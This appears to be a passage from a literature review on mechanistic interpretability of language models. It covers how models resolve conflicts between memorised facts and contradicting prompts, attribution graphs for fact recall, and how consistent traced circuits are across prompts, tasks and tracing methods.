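On the cleaner data, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced most of the original findings in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9b. Attention layers again contributed more than MLPs. In GPT-2 small, a single attention layer added at most about 1.3 logits to the false answer's lead, and a single MLP layer added at most about 0.7. Both models had specialised heads that attend to the false answer, and the heads that favoured the fact did so by suppressing copying. In Pythia, the contributions were smaller and came from more layers.

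The claim that the model holds the fact at the subject position replicated less well. In GPT-2 small, the true answer scored highest at the subject in early layers, although other positions also contributed. In Pythia, the true answer scored low at the subject in every layer and highest at the relation words in the first sentence, especially the last one. Dotsinski and colleagues point out that the original paper's Pythia results don't support the claim either.

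This doesn't contradict the causal tracing finding that MLPs supply facts at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues found that the vector at the subject can contain a fact without ranking it highly in the logit lens, so a low score at "iPhone" is weak evidence that the fact is missing there. Testing whether the model uses the fact would require intervening on the subject's vector in these prompts.

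The claim that a few heads control the answer transferred poorly to Llama 3.1 8B. The logit lens showed one head, 27.20, that strongly favours the false answer, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Dotsinski and colleagues tried switching off head 27.20 and, separately, multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favour the fact, 28.15 and 31.14, by 5. Both changes had only a mild effect, and the share of true answers rose from 15% to 22%.

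They suggest that Llama's heads may be less specialised, with the work spread over more of them, or that the logit lens may fail to find the heads that matter. The number of heads can't be the whole reason, because Pythia-6.9b has as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of their other results fit the second explanation. The logit lens showed almost no sign of either answer in Llama's first 15 layers, and the last layer alone produced about half of both answers' final logits. The method also measures only what a head adds directly to the answer, so it would miss a head that works by changing what later layers do. Ablating each head in turn and measuring the change in the answer would better test whether Llama has controlling heads. Without that test, the Llama result shows that the original search procedure doesn't transfer well, but doesn't establish that Llama lacks such heads.

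### From a repeated sentence to a question

The original template ends by repeating the words that came just before the false answer, which makes copying easy. After "iPhone was developed by Google", a model can complete the second "iPhone was developed by" with "Google" without using the meaning of either sentence. Dotsinski and colleagues therefore replaced the second sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They also tried replacing the opening word of the original template.

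The table shows the results for GPT-2 small. The percentages count only prompts that received the true or the false answer.

| Prompt | True answers | True answers, two heads amplified |
|---|---|---|
| "Review", repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Fact Check", repeated sentence | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Verify", repeated sentence | 4.3% | 42.7% |
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Validate", repeated sentence | 6.3% | 50.2% |
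| "Assess", repeated sentence | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| "Redefine", question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50% without any intervention, about as much as amplifying the two heads did. The 96% preference for the false answer in the original study therefore reflects repeated wording more than how GPT-2 small handles contradictory information in general. The opening word mattered much less, although the gain from amplifying the heads varied with it, from 29 to 44 percentage points.

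The question set isn't the same set of prompts. It has 4,329 prompts and includes only facts that GPT-2 small also recalls when asked a question, which may favour well-memorised facts. But this selection is unlikely to explain the rise. The model gave the true answer to only 304 of the original prompts. Even if all 304 had passed the new filter, they would make up just 7% of the question set. (This is a rough check, because the researchers also added some prompts from elsewhere.)

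The 94% in the last row exaggerates the effect of the heads because it leaves out more than 1,300 prompts to which GPT-2 small, with the heads amplified, gave neither answer. As a share of all 4,329 prompts, true answers rose from 50% to 64%. False answers fell by 1,996, but true answers rose by only 593. This supports the view that the heads suppress copying and don't recall facts, since the model often gave some other answer when it stopped giving the false one.

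Rewording lowered the false answer's final logit by about 20% in GPT-2 small, but by less than 10% in the larger models, Pythia-6.9b and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, this smaller drop still brought the false answer's average logit below the true answer's.

### Product names that contain the answer

Dotsinski and colleagues also used a classifier to sort the original GPT-2 prompts by topic. More than half fall into two of the 26 topics, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics". Nearly all of these prompts are about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually starts with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator", "Nintendo DS Lite" and "Microsoft Office 2007".

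A model can complete "Honda Aviator was developed by" correctly by copying "Honda" from the name, without having stored anything about the product. In such prompts, the contest may be between two words in the text instead of between memory and text. Saynova and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in CounterFact, in names that reveal a person's nationality.

Leaked answers could also explain why the fact appeared to be stored at the subject. In prompts about vehicles, the true answer scores high at the subject in GPT-2 small because it is one of the subject's words. In "Arts and Entertainment" prompts, which typically ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, neither answer scores high at the subject.

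Amplifying heads 10.7 and 11.10 made the true answer beat the false one most of the time in only three topics: vehicles, computers, and "Internet and Telecom". The heads that contributed most also differed slightly between topics. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that which heads are specialised depends on the topic.

This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The same two heads may suppress copying in every topic but change the answer only where the true one is a close second. A leaked answer such as "Honda" is probably a close second, and the heads didn't suppress it any more than usual because the researchers amplified attention only to the false answer. GPT-2 small may also know less about celebrities and films than about cars. The topic analysis used the original 10,000 prompts, nearly half of which the model completes incorrectly even without a contradiction, and the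 paper doesn't report how many of these fall in each topic.

Dotsinski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of leaked answers, topic and type of question. A comparison within one topic would help, such as products whose names contain the company ("Microsoft Office 2007") against products whose names don't ("iPhone").

They repeated the topic test on MQuAKE, a dataset for testing edits to a model's facts, which has more prompts about arts, sports and government. They extracted 8,346 prompts, but GPT-2 small completed only about 500 correctly, and just 228 remained after the other filters. In most topics, amplifying the heads had even less effect than on the original prompts. The largest relative gain was again in computers, where true answers rose from 2 to 8 of only nine prompts. "Arts and Entertainment" also improved, which doesn't fit the earlier result. With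 so few examples per topic, the MQuAKE results neither confirm nor rule out that the heads depend on the topic.

### The same heads in longer passages

All the prompts so far state the falsehood in one sentence. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports that late-layer "memory heads" and "context heads" control conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt, and that pruning them works across models, relations and prompt formats. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) note that this work used only conflicts in which the false answer replaces the true one in a sentence. They compared such sentences with coherent paragraphs that elaborate on the false claim and support it with evidence.

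In Gemma-2b, on questions about capitals, they took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. They then removed the same heads after a paragraph:

| Head removed | False answer, sentence | False answer, paragraph | True answer, sentence | True answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
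| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads had the opposite effect in paragraphs, so a head that seems to support memory in one kind of prompt can support the context in another.

The baseline probabilities may exaggerate the reversal. After a paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the true answer a probability of only 0.03, so almost any damage to the model was more likely to raise that probability than to lower it. Removing nearly any layer's attention or MLP did raise it, but lowered it when there was no contradiction. General damage doesn't explain why heads 8.0 and 15.6 kept their original effect, though, so the four heads do seem to differ.

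The effects of removing several heads also weren't additive. Li and colleagues found that, in paragraphs, removing the best single head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each of those heads had helped when removed alone.

### Fakepedia

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, had earlier used paragraphs to study where in the model recall happens. They took facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, replaced each answer with alternatives to which the model assigned very low probability, and had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph presenting each falsehood as true. One paragraph describes iOS 8 as "a revolutionary operating system developed by Nintendo" and then discusses Nintendo's games and characters. The collection, Fakepedia, contains 6,090 such paragraphs. They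 vary far more than templates do, but a language model wrote them for an experiment, and the query after each one is still a short template with the answer at the end.

How often a model followed the paragraph depended on how the researchers asked. With two options to choose from and no instruction to rely on the text, Llama 2 7B picked the paragraph's answer 1% of the time and Mistral-7B 90%. When completing a sentence instead, Llama 2 7B followed the paragraph 59% of the time and GPT-2 XL 37%.

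Monea and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B using the sentence-completion format. They replaced the subject's tokens with a meaningless marker, then restored the original values at one token position at a time, across all layers at once. Restoring the MLPs at the last subject token had a large effect when a model did not follow the paragraph, but no single component stood out when it did.

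This test extends the main causal tracing result to longer, more varied prompts and to a Llama model. MLPs at the last subject token still matter when a model ignores a contradicting paragraph and presumably answers from memory. The researchers restored the layers together, so the test doesn't show which ones are involved. It also groups all answers that differ from the paragraph's, so some may be errors rather than recalled facts.

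A classifier trained on GPT-2 XL's tracing results could tell with 92.8% accuracy whether an answer followed the paragraph, and its most useful input was the MLP effect at the last subject token. A classifier given only the answer's probabilities before and after the subject was corrupted reached 76.3%, so GPT-2 XL's confidence doesn't fully explain the result. Monea and colleagues didn't examine individual attention heads, so their Fakepedia experiments don't test whether a few heads control the outcome.

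### Behaviour in 31 models

Before the "Redefine" study, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". In Pythia-1.4b, head 15.7 promotes the true capital, and multiplying the content it copies by −0.7 made the model give the false capital 88% of the time. Raising the share of true answers was harder, and they warned that the mechanism doesn't necessarily generalise well.

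Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated this work on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They mainly measured how often each model gave the true or the false answer. They also read the last token's vector with the logit lens but did not intervene on any heads. Their results therefore show how the outcome varies with the prompt, but not whether other models have heads like 15.7 or the two in GPT-2 small.

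The outcome varied enormously with the wording. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, after the same false statement about a capital, the share of true answers was:

- 0% for "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- 71% for "The capital of Poland is"
- 95% for "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

In Qwen3-14B, the question led to copying and the repeated sentence mostly led to recall, the opposite of what Dotsinski and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Asking a question therefore doesn't favour recall in every model.

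It may also depend on the facts. Across the five wordings that Fouilhé and colleagues tried, the share of true answers varied by only 7 to 16 percentage points in the GPT-2 models, compared with the rise of 45 points in the "Redefine" study. Leaked answers might explain part of this difference. In "What company developed Honda Aviator? Answer:", the correct company appears just before the model has to answer, but a question about Poland's capital doesn't contain "Warsaw". Results by topic would help to check this, but Dotsinski and colleagues don't report them for the questions.

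Longer context had a more consistent effect when it supported the falsehood. Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens increased the share of false answers in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19).

Irrelevant text had a less consistent effect across models. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8b, 128 tokens of this text raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%, but similar text lowered the share by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. Natural documents usually contain irrelevant sentences too, so a head's influence measured on a two-sentence prompt may not hold for a longer document, even within the same model.

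Some copying depends little on meaning. When the researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-160m still preferred "London" 97% of the time, about as often as without the negation. In Pythia-12b, the negation reduced this preference from 51% to 9%. Smaller models may therefore be a poor guide to how larger ones handle contradictions, and most of the detailed tracing of this conflict comes from GPT-2 small.

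In all the families, the logit lens showed a clear gap between the scores of the true and false answers only in the second half of the network. This roughly matches where the original study found the two answers competing in GPT-2 small, in the late layers. But the logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so the answer may be determined earlier than the method can detect.

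## Circuits traced one prompt at a time in Gemma, Pythia and Claude

In the "Redefine" prompts, the most important heads differed somewhat between topics, and an average over all the prompts would hide such differences. Researchers can instead trace each prompt separately and compare the traces. A single trace doesn't need a set of prompts with equal lengths and matching positions, so it can in principle start from any text. But it may describe only that one prompt, so researchers have to check which parts recur elsewhere.

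### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced single prompts in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers asked whether the model first works out that the state is Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

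Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers train a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers that reproduces their output from a large dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They run the prompt through a version of the model that uses these features in place of the MLPs but keeps the attention weights from the original run.
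3. They estimate how strongly each active feature directly influences other features and the answer. The resulting network of tokens, features and answers is an attribution graph.
4. They remove the weakest parts of the graph and group features with similar meanings.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers tested the intermediate step by replacing the Texas features with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is causal evidence that it uses the state to find the capital.

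Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore selected successes and don't show how often the model recalls facts in such clear steps. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can't show why a head attends to one word rather than another. This makes them hard to compare with the tracings of sentiment and fact recall that describe what particular heads attend to.

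### Swapping Dallas for Oakland in Gemma

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, compared the graphs of two similar fact prompts in Gemma-2-2B. He took 39 influential features from the graph for Dallas (state capital Austin) and checked how they behaved when he changed the entity to Oakland (state capital Sacramento). He counted a feature as transferred if its activation patterns on the two prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.80.

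By this definition, 25 of the 39 features (64%) transferred. In the 26-layer model, their average layer was 6.3, compared with 16.4 for the 14 that failed. The transferred features mostly respond to words such as "capital" and "state" or to the relation between them, while the failed ones mostly promote a particular answer, such as "Austin". Birardi concludes that early layers perform computations that the model can reuse for other entities and that late layers specialise in the output.

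The 64% comes from a single pair of prompts, and Birardi describes his validation as correlational. He measured when features were active but didn't switch any off. In his data, how strongly a feature activated had almost no correlation with its estimated influence on the answer (r = 0.02), so a feature equally active in both prompts may not contribute equally to both answers.

The result also follows partly from the design. The model processes text from left to right, so a feature that is active only on the words before the entity must have the same activation in both prompts. This may be why the transferred features had an average similarity of 1.000, with no variation. Near the output, a feature that promotes "Austin" has no role in a prompt whose answer is "Sacramento".

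Late features that aren't tied to one answer would better test whether depth matters. Birardi describes one in layer 20 that promotes the word "capital", and his comparison suggests that features of this kind were about equally active for Dallas and Oakland. Transfer may therefore depend more on what a feature represents than on its layer.

It isn't entirely clear which prompts Birardi used. He gives them as "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of California is", but he also lists features for "Dallas" and "containing", which suggests he used the longer wording of the Anthropic example.

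### The name-completion circuit on altered prompts

Most research on whether a task has a single circuit uses indirect object identification, not sentiment or fact recall. In this task, a model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with the other name in the text, "Mary". According to the original tracing in GPT-2 small, the circuit finds the names in the text, discards any name that appears twice and outputs the one that remains.

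*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this account on prompts where the procedure should fail. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, so both names appear twice. Another mentions Mary three times. The table shows the logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names appear twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
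| Correct name appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

A difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability, so GPT-2 small can still do the task when the supposed procedure would leave it with no name to output.

The circuit alone does even better than the full model on both variants, but this is a side effect of ablating everything outside the circuit. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John", which is always the wrong answer. Removing all other inputs therefore steers the circuit toward suppressing "John". In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

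The researchers also searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The circuits they found contained every component of the original, plus some connections from the added words. The overlap in connections was 92% for the variant with both names repeated and 85% for the one with three mentions of "Mary". So the components carried over to longer prompts, though the original description of their procedure didn't fully hold. Both variants are still templates that keep the original beginning and end, so this is a fairly mild test of the components.

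### Different name orders, different circuits

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced name completion one prompt at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They start from the components that directly affect the answer and work backwards. When an attention head attends from one token to another, they look for a small set of earlier signals whose removal would bring that attention below a threshold. The method needs neither a contrasting prompt nor a transcoder.

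They wrote 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced those that each model completed correctly. They then grouped the circuits by similarity:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two families according to the order of the names.
- In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording, and name order made little difference.
- In Gemma-2 2B, neither feature separated them cleanly. Circuits from the same template were hardly more alike than circuits in general, so smaller details of the prompt may matter.

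Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task. Their best example of a difference in mechanism is head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, which copies the answer to the end of the prompt. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses this mark to find the answer. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name in the pair, so the mark doesn't help and head 9.9 relies on more general signs of parallel structure.

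A list of important heads would miss this difference, because head 9.9 appears in both circuits. The families also stood out more clearly when Franco and colleagues compared the signals between components than when they compared only the components or the connections.

A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, such as "second item in parallel pair". The descriptions passed a statistical check for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the newest and largest of the three models.

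Separate families can also share much of their procedure. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a prompt containing "working at the" with one containing "commuting to the". Most of the heads with similar signals were the same heads in both prompts and did the same job with different words. Wording therefore seems to change Pythia's procedure less than the grouping suggests.

Makou and colleagues point out that the study didn't run the circuit from one family on another family's prompts. The circuits could therefore differ in form but still do the same thing. The evidence for a real difference is strongest for name order in GPT-2 small, where the signals into head 9.9 differ and there is a plausible reason why they should.

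### Different connections, possibly the same mechanism

Makou and colleagues take the opposite view of circuits that look different. Based on their copying task with common and rare words, they argue that a circuit search often has to select from several connections that work equally well, and that small differences in the input can change which one it selects.

Their measurements of overlap support this. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits found with different samples of equally common words shared 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. For words of different frequency, the overlap was 36.6%. The circuits therefore differed almost as much when word frequency stayed the same as when it changed.

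To check that they could detect a real difference in mechanism, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, which resembles the competition between copying and recall in the "Redefine" prompts. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depend on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

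In Pythia, by contrast, connections that Makou and colleagues call specific to one frequency range improved accuracy on other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. But this test seems less demanding than they describe. They define specific connections as those found in only one of five conditions (four frequency ranges and a mixed sample). Adding these to the core shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 in Pythia-1.4b, closing the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. Elsewhere, however, they report that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. These results are hard to reconcile unless the test added everything outside the core, including connections shared by several conditions, which would naturally help with several frequency ranges.

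Another of their tests has a similar weakness. They copied the vector at the last token of one prompt into a prompt whose words had a different frequency. In the four larger models, this produced the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then the vector may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model used different mechanisms for the two prompts.

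The better evidence is that the larger core, which most conditions share, achieves near-complete performance, so the model is unlikely to need a separate mechanism for rare words. The full circuits weren't completely interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but those found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words have more connections. On subject–verb agreement, where the rarer-word circuits weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

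The models also reached their final prediction later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through their layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%), and this difference doesn't depend on the choice of connections. A single mechanism can therefore work at different depths on different inputs, which is a problem for studies that identify a mechanism by its layer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* provides further evidence that a circuit's structure doesn't identify a unique mechanism. Its method searches for several circuits for the same task, penalising overlap between them, and it found structurally distinct circuits that each met the usual tests of a good circuit. This fits the view of Makou and colleagues that different circuits needn't come from different inputs. But the paper describes the alternatives as competing mechanisms, whereas Makou and colleagues argue for one mechanism that a search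 can represent as many different circuits. The sufficiency of each circuit doesn't settle which view is right, because the full model may use all of them or only some.

The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Franco and colleagues changed the sentence structure, while Makou and colleagues changed only the words in a fixed pattern. Makou and colleagues also compared connections between components, not the signals that pass along them, so they would count a connection as shared even if it carried different information. GPT-2 small could therefore use different signals for different name orders while Pythia copies rare and common words in the same way.

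*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In Makou and colleagues' summary, the algorithm stayed stable while individual components changed, so the two need separate tests. The tasks included name completion, so this result is also not direct evidence about sentiment or fact recall.

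### Consistency across prompts and across tasks

Components that appear in the circuits for many prompts of one task are not necessarily the mechanism for that task, because they may also appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) checked for this overlap in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, a question about colours given in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions.

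For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each part of the model affects the answer and kept the top 10% of parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least half of these sets. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two methods to estimate the effects, EAP-IG and RelP.

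"Reuse" in the table is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. "Specificity" is how much accuracy a task loses when the researchers set its own circuit to zero, minus the average it loses when they set another task's circuit to zero.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
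| Specificity | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The attention heads and MLP layers in a task's circuit are much the same from prompt to prompt, but removing the ones found for a different task hurts performance nearly as much. The neurons are much more specific to a task but vary greatly between prompts. So whether a model appears to have one circuit for a task depends heavily on whether researchers count heads and layers or individual neurons.

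Some of the consistency in the larger parts is almost inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers in total, so the top 10% contains about 23 of them. With EAP-IG, over 90% of the parts in the Gemma circuits are MLP layers. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so any two sets of 23 must share at least 20. This also makes it hard for circuits to differ between tasks, so the low specificity in Gemma doesn't show that the model processes addition and science questions in the same way.

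The circuit found also depends on the tracing method. For the same task, circuits of heads and MLP layers from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If two studies use different methods, a mismatch between their circuits is therefore weak evidence that their models or prompts work differently.

The general pattern has exceptions. Removing the heads and MLP layers found only in the circuit for addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. Removing the neurons for name completion left accuracy on that task unchanged, perhaps because the model completes names mainly with attention heads, as the original circuit in GPT-2 small suggests. A tracing of sentiment or facts would need its own test of specificity, since the results for one task don't predict those for another. The nine heads in GPT-2's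 sentiment circuit, for example, could be specific to sentiment even if most such circuits aren't specific to their tasks.

Li and Subramani also tried learned features in Gemma-2-2B, using a different dictionary from Birardi's. Feature circuits were about as task-specific as neuron circuits, but only slightly more consistent between prompts. Birardi's 64% therefore seems high as a guide to other fact prompts. His two prompts differed in little more than the place they named, and prompts that also differ in wording or relation would probably share fewer features.
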